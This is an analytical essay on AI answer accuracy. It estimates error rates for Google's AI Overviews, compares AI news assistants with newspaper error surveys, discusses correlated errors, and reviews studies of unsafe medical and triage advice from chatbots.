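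Errors in the test also inflate the measured error rate. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers found that 15 of these were mistakes by the grader and 28 were due to faulty questions, such as ones with two correct answers. The person had made only 13 real errors, so they scored 94.4% despite being right 98.7% of the time.

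If faulty questions added the same 2.8 percentage points to the Overviews' measured error rate, their true error rate on SimpleQA in February was nearer 6% than 9%. It would be nearer 5% if Oumi's grader was also as harsh as OpenAI's. These corrections are rough, because an Overview that repeats a mistake in the answer key is wrongly marked correct, and Oumi had already made some allowance for grading errors.

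Oumi replied to the complaint about faulty questions that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version that Haas and colleagues produced. But similar scores don't show that the faulty questions were harmless, because the cleanup included two changes that largely cancelled out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correcting answers and removing bad questions raised its score from 54.0% to 58.4%, and then dropping questions that all the leading models could answer lowered it to 55.6%. Faulty questions also matter more for a system that is usually right. Three points would be a third of the Overviews' measured errors, but a small part of the errors of a model that is wrong nearly half the time.

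Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the answers, and people checked a small sample of the grades. Oumi correctly argues that researchers can measure a grader's mistakes and allow for them, but a small sample gives an imprecise measurement. Because the error rate is only 9%, a grader that was wrong about even 2% of answers could noticeably change that rate.

The answers can also change between searches. The Times reported that Google may give a correct Overview and an incorrect one for the same query seconds apart, and Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews were less consistent between two runs than ordinary search results were. Over thousands of questions this variation mostly averages out, leaving a margin of error of about one percentage point. A bigger concern is that Oumi repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared at first, while most people would have read the ordinary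 results. Google says it shows Overviews where it has high confidence in their quality, so the repeated searches may have collected some that it would usually hold back.

The test could make the Overviews look more accurate than they were, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question and an Overview usually contains other facts. An Overview could give the right year for a museum's opening, get the founder's name wrong, and still count as correct.

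### What Google's objection leaves standing

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that the study had "serious holes" and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". He is right that nobody can calculate a precise number of errors across all of Google's traffic from these 4,326 questions, but a rough estimate can still be informative. The next table shows how the estimate changes with lower error rates.

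| Error rate | Wrong Overviews an hour, 13.7% coverage | Wrong Overviews an hour, 43% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7 million | 22 million |
| 5% | 4 million | 12 million |
| 1% | 0.8 million | 2.5 million |

If only 1% of Overviews were wrong on ordinary searches, that would still be 19 million to 59 million wrong answers a day. Google's objection is a good reason to doubt the figure of "tens of millions an hour", but it hardly weakens the case that the number is very large.

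The improvement between October and February also survives the objection fairly well. Oumi used the same questions and the same method both times, so faulty questions would have lowered both scores. The error rate fell from 15% to 9%, a drop of two fifths. Yet the error count may have risen, since Similarweb's estimate of coverage went from about 15% to 43% as Overviews spread. With 15% coverage and a 15% error rate there would be about 13 million wrong Overviews an hour, compared with 22 million at 43% and 9%. (The dates of the coverage and accuracy figures don't match exactly, so this is only an illustration.)

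Google has not offered a better error rate. According to the Times, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's published tests, but those tests covered the model working alone, and Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. Google said in its 2024 statement that it had evaluated Overviews on samples of typical user queries before launch, and an error rate from such a sample would answer the company's objection.

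The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* raises a different problem. Oumi did not compare Overviews with what people would have found through ordinary search results, so we can't tell whether Overviews leave people better or worse informed. The person who answered OpenAI's 1,000 questions made very few real errors, but someone whose job is to look up answers carefully is a poor substitute for a typical Google user.

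A single false answer can also have consequences, whatever the overall error rate. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Correct answers with sources that don't support them

Each Overview links to web pages, which in principle let the reader check it. Oumi tested whether those pages supported the Overviews' claims. Accuracy improved between October and February, but the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

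This is a strict standard, because an Overview fails if even one of its claims is unsupported. Oumi found that the sources supported 67% of individual claims. It compared each Overview with the specific passages Google had linked to, along with the pages' titles and addresses. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may have used other text on the same pages, so some claims it marked as unsupported may have had support there.

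Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by checking the full text of the pages. They split the Overviews from their trending queries into 98,020 separate claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the pages that its Overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support:

- The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims.
- At least one cited page contradicted 2.7% of them.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4% of them.

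Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 11.0% figure is still likely too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some Overviews also gave live information, such as temperatures, that had changed on the cited page by the time the researchers' software read it.

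Part of the gap between Xu and colleagues' 11% and Oumi's figure of more than half comes from their different denominators. Xu and colleagues found an average of about 13 claims per Overview, and at least one unsupported claim in 58% of Overviews. Oumi's per-claim figure of 33% is still three times as high as theirs. Checking only the linked passages probably explains some of the remaining difference, and there may also be fewer good pages about obscure facts than about the week's sports results.

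A claim can be true even if none of the cited pages mentions it, as with many of the answers Oumi rated correct. An Overview can also be wrong because it faithfully repeats a false source. When Google's system answered the question about eating rocks, it linked to a website that had republished a satirical article. Xu and colleagues' method could count such an answer as well supported.

For this reason, their study doesn't update Oumi's 91%. There seems to be no later test of how often Overviews are correct on ordinary searches, and the February result is already old for this technology. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's on a different set of tests. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.) Overviews' error rate may have fallen again since February.

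### How often people check

Few readers open the sources cited in an Overview, which reduces the damage that poor sources do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the Pew browsing records, which covered 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

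Overviews tend to appear for questions, and people asking a quick question might click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for differences between users, and the pattern remained. Their study was observational, so they don't claim that Overviews caused the pattern. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of causation. In that experiment, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users reported no greater satisfaction.

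The 1% may be slightly too low. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which produced Overviews, so some people may have seen a different page in March. They also recorded only the first three sources cited in each Overview, so they would have missed clicks on any others.

If people treat wrong Overviews the same way as correct ones, no one clicks on a cited source for about 99 in 100 wrong answers. That figure doesn't measure how often people believe and act on wrong answers. Some readers already know the answer, some check it elsewhere, and some lose interest. Others rely on what they read. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026), a journalist who covers AI, admits to usually typing in a question and trusting whatever the AI answers. Browsing records can't distinguish these readers, because all of them may close the page without clicking on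 anything.

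## News answers compared with newspapers and encyclopaedias

To judge whether AI answers leave people better or worse informed, we need to know how often people's other sources are wrong. News is a useful test case because researchers have measured errors in both AI answers and newspapers.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news, as The Decoder reported in *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found a "significant issue" in 51% of the answers. The share ranged from just over 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*.

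The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for their difficulty. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context. They also graded whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added opinions that the source did not contain. They counted an accuracy error as a significant issue if it could materially mislead the reader.

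They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and some kind of issue in 81%. Gemini did by far the worst overall, but not on factual accuracy.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

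The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately. Sourcing issues included giving no sources. Therefore, only readers who wanted to check the answers had reason to avoid this version of Gemini.

Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Easier questions may explain part of that fall, because the second study had to fix its questions further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories. By contrast, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But the tools declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and had stopped declining by August 2025. As a share of the questions they answered, false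 claims rose from about 26% to 35%.

The EBU does not seem to have repeated its study in 2026, but others have tested newer models. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News reports. The best of them got about 95% right when choosing from a list of answers. Scores fell by 11 to 13 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, though two of the researchers give the drop as 16 to 17 points in a Stanford HAI article, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). When the researchers added one false detail to each question, GPT-5 scored 19% and Grok 4 scored 70%. In a separate test, the company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).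 The choice of questions affects these error rates at least as much as the choice of chatbot does.

### How often newspapers are wrong

Since the 1930s, researchers have measured newspaper errors by sending published stories to the people quoted in them. In the largest of these surveys, published in 2005, Scott Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers and got 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the people quoted found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. They most often complained of being misquoted (21% of stories) or of a wrong headline (15%). On average, they rated the severity of the errors 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

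Porlezza and Russ-Mohl note that the figure rises to 61% if it includes "subjective" errors, such as leaving out essential information or sensationalising the story. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, although only 15% of the Italians surveyed replied. There seems to have been no comparable survey since, so the best human baseline for news dates from before most newspapers' websites mattered much to their readers.

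### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

It is tempting to set the EBU's figures beside Maier's and see which is larger. The result depends on which figures one picks.

| AI answers (EBU) | US newspaper stories (Maier) | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significant factual inaccuracy: 17% | Any factual error: 48% | AI is far more accurate |
| Any factual inaccuracy: 48% | Any factual error: 48% | No difference |
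| Any issue: 81% | Any factual or subjective error: 61% | AI is worse |

None of these conclusions is sound, and the exact tie in the middle row is a coincidence. One problem is that stories and answers are different units, since a newspaper story usually contains more facts than a chatbot's answer. Suppose a reporter and a chatbot each get 2% of facts wrong, and each error is independent of the others. A story with 30 facts then has a 45% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 10 facts has an 18% chance. The chatbot would look much better even though both are equally reliable on each fact.

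The graders also differ. People quoted in a story know their own job titles and how to spell their names, so they will catch mistakes that no outside checker would notice. They may also call a fair summary of their words a misquotation. Porlezza and colleagues cite several studies in which sources and reporters disagreed about what counted as an error. In an Irish study they describe, only 3.4% of the sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious, but when the researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in more than half.

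Grading may also have varied within the EBU study. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers it assessed, while the BBC found them in 37%, although both worked in English. DW's journalists may have been stricter, but the two sets of answers also differed because each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own articles where possible.

Newspapers and AI assistants also make different kinds of errors. Misquotation is the most common factual error in newspapers, but only 39% of the AI answers contained a direct quotation. The assistants did worst on whether their links supported their claims, and nobody graded the newspapers on that. The assistants also often gave outdated answers. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, three of them still named him as Pope, a mistake a newspaper would be very unlikely to make. One of those three answers even included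 the date of his death.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test would compare the assistant's answers with answers to the same questions from the source that people would otherwise have used, without telling the graders which were which. The EBU hid the assistants' names from its graders, so they had little opportunity to favour Copilot over Gemini. But the graders knew that every answer came from an AI system, and they may have been harder on those answers than they would have been on a colleague's article, especially as their employers compete with the assistants for readers.

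The test should also use the product the public uses. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested several AI models in August 2026, and companies objected that it had used the developer versions instead of the consumer ones.

The journal Nature came close to a fair test in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in December 2005. Nature sent experts pairs of entries on the same scientific subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the experts found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, too few to show whether one was more prone to them.

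Britannica called the study "fatally flawed". It complained that Nature had given the experts only excerpts of some entries, had pieced others together from several articles, and had not checked whether the errors they reported were real. Nature refused to retract the study and pointed out that the experts had not known which encyclopaedia they were judging. This answers the complaint about unchecked errors well, since careless experts would have made mistakes about both encyclopaedias. It answers the complaint about excerpts less well, because an expert who sees only part of an entry may report something as missing that the full entry includes. That would bias the result if Nature cut Britannica's entries more than Wikipedia's.

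The closest equivalent for AI and news is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). With NewsGuard, the US broadcaster wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left it unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the search engines' AI summaries did so more often still.

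NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page passed if it had one good link, even one the reader might never open. The chatbots did better than the search results and the summaries did worse, but both would have compared more favourably under a stricter definition of failure. The summaries also appeared for only some of the questions, fewer than half in Bing's case. Google objected, correctly, that such queries are rare, and the result may not hold for questions about football or tax.

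Thirty questions are also too few to detect small differences. If an assistant were wrong 20% of the time and the alternative 15%, a study would need about 900 answers from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An even better study would randomly assign people to an assistant or to their usual sources and then test what they believe, because the results would reflect which links they opened and what they ignored.

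### Replacing human sources or adding to them

These comparisons matter because even a large number of AI errors may be fewer than the alternative would produce. The 20 million wrong AI Overviews an hour estimated in the previous section would be an improvement if the same searches would otherwise have led people to 25 million wrong answers. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, also points out that search engines were never perfectly useful or neutral. Driverless cars can be compared with the record of human drivers, but nobody keeps a similar record for news.

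However, the comparison assumes that people use AI instead of human sources, when they may use both. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of people in a global survey now use chatbots for news, up three points from 2025. In Britain about one in five adults do, yet the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). AI is clearly replacing some use of human sources too. The EBU report says the Financial Times has lost 25% to 30% of its traffic from search.

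Suppose an assistant and a newspaper are each wrong 20% of the time, and someone asks the assistant 100 questions. If they would otherwise have looked up all 100 in the newspaper, the assistant adds no errors. If they would have looked up only 40, the assistant gives them 12 wrong answers and 48 right ones to the other 60 questions. Whether those extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm the 12 wrong ones do. Comparing error rates would show no difference between the assistant and the newspaper in either case.

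A second objection is that AI answers lack signs of reliability that readers would have elsewhere. A newspaper story has a date and a named publisher, and regular readers learn which papers to distrust. An assistant writes about everything in the same assured tone. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which hardly any user would spend. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In BBC research published alongside the EBU study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. If people believe more of what an assistant tells them, they will act on a larger share of its errors, and it could do more harm than a newspaper with the same error rate.

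This objection is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference, and newspapers' own signals are imperfect. The EBU report argues that media organisations have "robust processes" for correcting their errors, but in another of Maier's studies, described by Slate, people found factual errors in 1,220 US newspaper stories, and the papers corrected 23 of them. Assistants also sometimes give warnings that a page of links would not. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI was less helpful when it repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and included no caveat until the sixth paragraph.

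### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Even a perfectly fair comparison of error rates doesn't show how many people receive the same error. If 1,000 people ask 1,000 different human sources the same question, the sources' errors will be at least partly independent, whereas if they all ask one AI model, they may all get the same error.

Suppose 1,000 people rely on sources that are each wrong 10% of the time. They could use separate sources that err independently, or they could all use one model that gives everyone the same answer.

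| | Separate sources | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of people misled per question | 100 | 100 |
| Questions on which most people are misled | Almost none | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the majority in a group of five is wrong | 0.9% | 10% |

The error rate and the average number of errors are the same whether people use separate sources or the same model, but people with separate sources can correct one another. If five friends compare answers from separate sources, they will nearly always find that most of them are right. Friends who all asked the same model will agree even when it is wrong, and may take their agreement as confirmation.

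If each error harms only the person who believes it, the expected harm is the same whether the errors are independent or correlated. Correlation increases the harm when it depends on many people being wrong together. If one voter in ten has the wrong date for an election, some of the lost votes will cancel out, and friends and neighbours will correct many of the mistaken voters. If everyone who asked an AI system has the same wrong date, the error could change the result.

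Anthropic acknowledges the problem in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution lists scale and correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Claude interacts with enormous numbers of people. Because all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), they tend to make the same choices, and consistent mistakes compound.

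Models from different companies can also make the same errors, because they use the same sources. The three assistants that named the wrong Pope came from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, English Wikipedia was the most-cited source, even though five of the six sets of questions were in other languages. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. Anyone else whose question led to that website could have received the same wrong answer.

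But the table exaggerates the contrast. Google's Overviews can vary from one search to the next, and chatbots from different companies often rely on different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Human sources also aren't independent of one another. Porlezza and colleagues describe German research that found that about 90% of news agency reports were correct, but that newspapers reprinted the errors in the rest without correcting them.

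A shared error is also easier to fix. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, which protects everyone who asks later but doesn't help those who have already read the wrong answer. A newspaper can print a correction where some of the same readers will see it, whereas someone who asked a chatbot last month is unlikely to find out that its answer has changed.

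## Medical advice: how serious the errors are and which ones people act on

Some wrong medical answers are as harmless as a wrong date in a news answer usually is, but others may persuade someone having a severe asthma attack to wait until the next day to get help. Researchers who test medical AI therefore often grade errors by severity, and a few have studied what people do with the answers.

### Errors graded by the harm they could do

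*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, three doctors rated how much every plausible action, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, would help or harm the patient. An AI system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme rating.

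Wu and colleagues have since updated the study with 2026 models. Across 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The specialised tools, which search medical literature before they answer, made the fewest.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the AI's plan as complete, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real injury. The cases were puzzling enough that a doctor wanted a specialist's opinion, so the rates are probably too high for everyday questions about colds and rashes. The AI model that marked the answers was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

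Wu and colleagues ranked the systems by giving mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights for the stable rankings they produced, not because anyone had found that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one. The harm per error is still unknown, but even rough weights can separate systems that have the same error rate. Suppose two systems each make 20 errors in 100 cases. One makes 18 mild errors and two severe ones, for a weighted total of 66, while the other makes 12 mild errors and eight severe ones, for a total of 204.

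### Equal accuracy, unequal severity

Chatbots can differ in how often their answers are unsafe even when their overall rates of problems don't clearly differ. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 222 common questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", in late 2024. Doctors who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer found problems in 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31.5% of those from GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of GPT-4o's unsafe, a statistically significant difference.

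About a quarter of Claude's problematic answers were unsafe, compared with about two fifths of GPT-4o's. The others had lesser faults, such as confusing writing. One of GPT-4o's unsafe answers suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, although babies under six months should not have water. Companies have since replaced these models, and only one doctor judged each answer, so the study is more useful as evidence that the severity of errors can vary separately from their frequency than as a guide to choosing a chatbot.

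Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, found a pair of models with almost exactly the same error rate. Wang tested 21 openly available models on 10,000 questions about law, history, biology and other subjects, and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% wrong, partly because the test included trick questions. Wang then described the severity of each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

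**log₁₀ N = a − b × m**

Here N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a depends on the total number of errors, and b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. The value of b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, so in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

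The result is fragile. The ranking of models by b mostly did not hold when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, and b was almost unrelated to a simpler measure of how many errors were grave. Wang's main claim, that 85 pairs of models had similar accuracy but clearly different values of b, rests on human ratings of only about 35 answers per model. With AI judges, the number of pairs was 31. The study supports the idea that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, but it is not strong enough to say confidently which model is worse.

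*Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* compared five chatbots on questions about a chronic bladder condition. It found significant differences in accuracy but detected no significant difference in safety. Each chatbot gave between 3 and 5 unsafe answers out of 58. If those were the true rates, a test would need roughly 800 answers from each chatbot to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Severe errors are rarer than errors in general, so measuring them takes much larger tests.

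High average accuracy doesn't settle how risky a chatbot is either. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* reports that five chatbots averaged 92.96% accuracy on dental emergencies, and calls the remaining error rate "clinically unacceptable". That may be right, but it depends on what people would have done after reading the wrong answers.

### Do chatbots recognise emergencies?

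In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbot had recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

The 52% comes from only 64 of the test's 960 responses. Those 64 answered variations on four written cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In 33 of them, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. It made no such mistake in another 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. Combining the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health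 misses real emergencies, because neither set of cases matches the mix that people bring to it.

ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care for 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home. That wastes time and money but is much less dangerous than missing an emergency. An overall error rate would count the two mistakes equally.

The format of the answers also mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and had not let it ask the patient any questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four emergency cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in several formats (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026).

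| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The answers themselves are less alarming than the 50% figure. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The AI models that graded the answers had to put this advice into one of the four categories, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe, and also doubted that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

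Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. They didn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested the underlying models through the companies' developer services and not the product itself.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) later tested the consumer versions of three chatbots on a wider range of cases. In July 2026, they asked each chatbot 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies. Lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

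| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

Grok gave about twice as many unacceptable answers as ChatGPT and made three times as many major safety errors. But the counts are small, and the 8% and 22% represent only 4 and 11 missed emergencies.

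Multiplying the overall rate of safety errors by the number of health queries people send would be misleading, because a third of the test questions described emergencies. The rate for emergencies is easier to apply, provided that the test cases resemble real ones. If 1% of a million questions about breathing described an emergency, a chatbot that under-triaged 8% of those emergencies would give 800 people advice that could delay urgent treatment. The last row of the table shows that the same question can get a safe answer one week and an unsafe one the next, so some of the risk depends on chance.

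### Health answers in Google Search

Many people get AI health advice through Google's AI Overviews, without opening a chatbot. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Overviews appeared for 84% of them. For 22%, the page also had one of Google's older featured snippets, and in a third of those cases the two gave inconsistent information.

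If an Overview and a snippet contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the audit doesn't show which. Two answers can also agree and both be wrong, so the rate of inconsistency is not an error rate. Of the Overviews, 97% were relevant to the query, but only 11% contained any medical safeguard. Only 7% of snippets contained one, so Google's short answers usually lacked such cautions even before it added AI.

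Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran a larger audit in September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench. This is a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published along with doctors' marking schemes. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and the results look very different depending on the measure:

- They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy.
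- They earned 21.6% of the points for completeness.
- Where the marking scheme included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed.
- Where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim.
- Where the question described an emergency, 94.9% advised care with the right urgency.

Someone could therefore describe these Overviews as 93% free of factual errors or as 54% accurate. Of the accuracy points lost, 89% were for missing content, not false statements. The accuracy score isn't the share of Overviews that were correct, so it doesn't contradict Oumi's finding that 91% of Overviews answered short factual questions correctly. The 22.2% is more worrying, because more than a quarter of the Overviews that had passed the general check still made a claim that doctors had warned against.

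Agnoli and colleagues used an AI model to mark the answers. OpenAI had designed the marking schemes for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer, which partly explains the low score for completeness. The questions were also longer than most searches, although the main results held for the shorter ones.

Google has removed some health answers because of particular errors, without a public estimate of how common such errors are. In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found false and misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews, including some about liver tests that experts called "dangerous" and "alarming" (Gregory, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, 2026). The Overviews gave normal ranges for test results without considering the patient's age, sex or ethnicity (Android Authority, *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*,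 2026). People with serious liver disease could therefore have concluded that they were healthy.

Google then stopped showing Overviews for two queries, one about normal results for "liver blood tests" and one about "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. IBTimes UK reported in *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* that slightly different wording could still produce an Overview. Google declined to discuss individual removals but said it acts when Overviews lack context or break its policies. Edwards (2026) mentions in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* that the Guardian had also found a serious error about pancreatic cancer.

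The severity of the liver-test errors seems to have prompted a quick response, but it removed answers to only two exact phrases, so it protects only people who type those phrases. Eight months later, Agnoli and colleagues still found Overviews for nearly every health question they tried.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

An error in an answer injures someone only if the person reads it, believes it and acts on it. Doctors, pharmacists and relatives must then miss the mistake, and the action must do physical harm. The shares in this table are invented to show how these stages combine.

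| Stage | Share that reaches it from the previous stage | Severe errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | | 10,000 |
| The user reads the error | 80% | 8,000 |
| The user believes it | 60% | 4,800 |
| The user acts on it | 50% | 2,400 |
| Nobody catches the mistake in time | 70% | 1,680 |
| It causes an injury | 10% | 168 |

Here the share acted on is 24%, and about one error in 60 leads to an injury. Because the shares are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the number of injuries. A company can therefore reduce harm without making its AI's answers more accurate, for example by helping people notice the errors.

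An omission, by contrast, can harm someone who simply carries on as before, for example when a chatbot fails to tell them to go to hospital. They are safe only if they already know what the answer left out or learn it elsewhere. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured some of these stages in a randomised experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

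| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The models alone failed to identify a relevant condition about 5% of the time, while people using them failed at least about 65% of the time. A company that published only the first figure would badly mislead people about its product. The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies that more than half of the control group failed too.

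Some of the models' knowledge went unused because people didn't describe the scenario fully. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many participants then left it out of their final answer. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

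These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining an illness, and might have taken more care if they had really been in pain. But the experiment shows why testing a model alone, as Xiao and colleagues did, isn't enough to predict how well its users will do.
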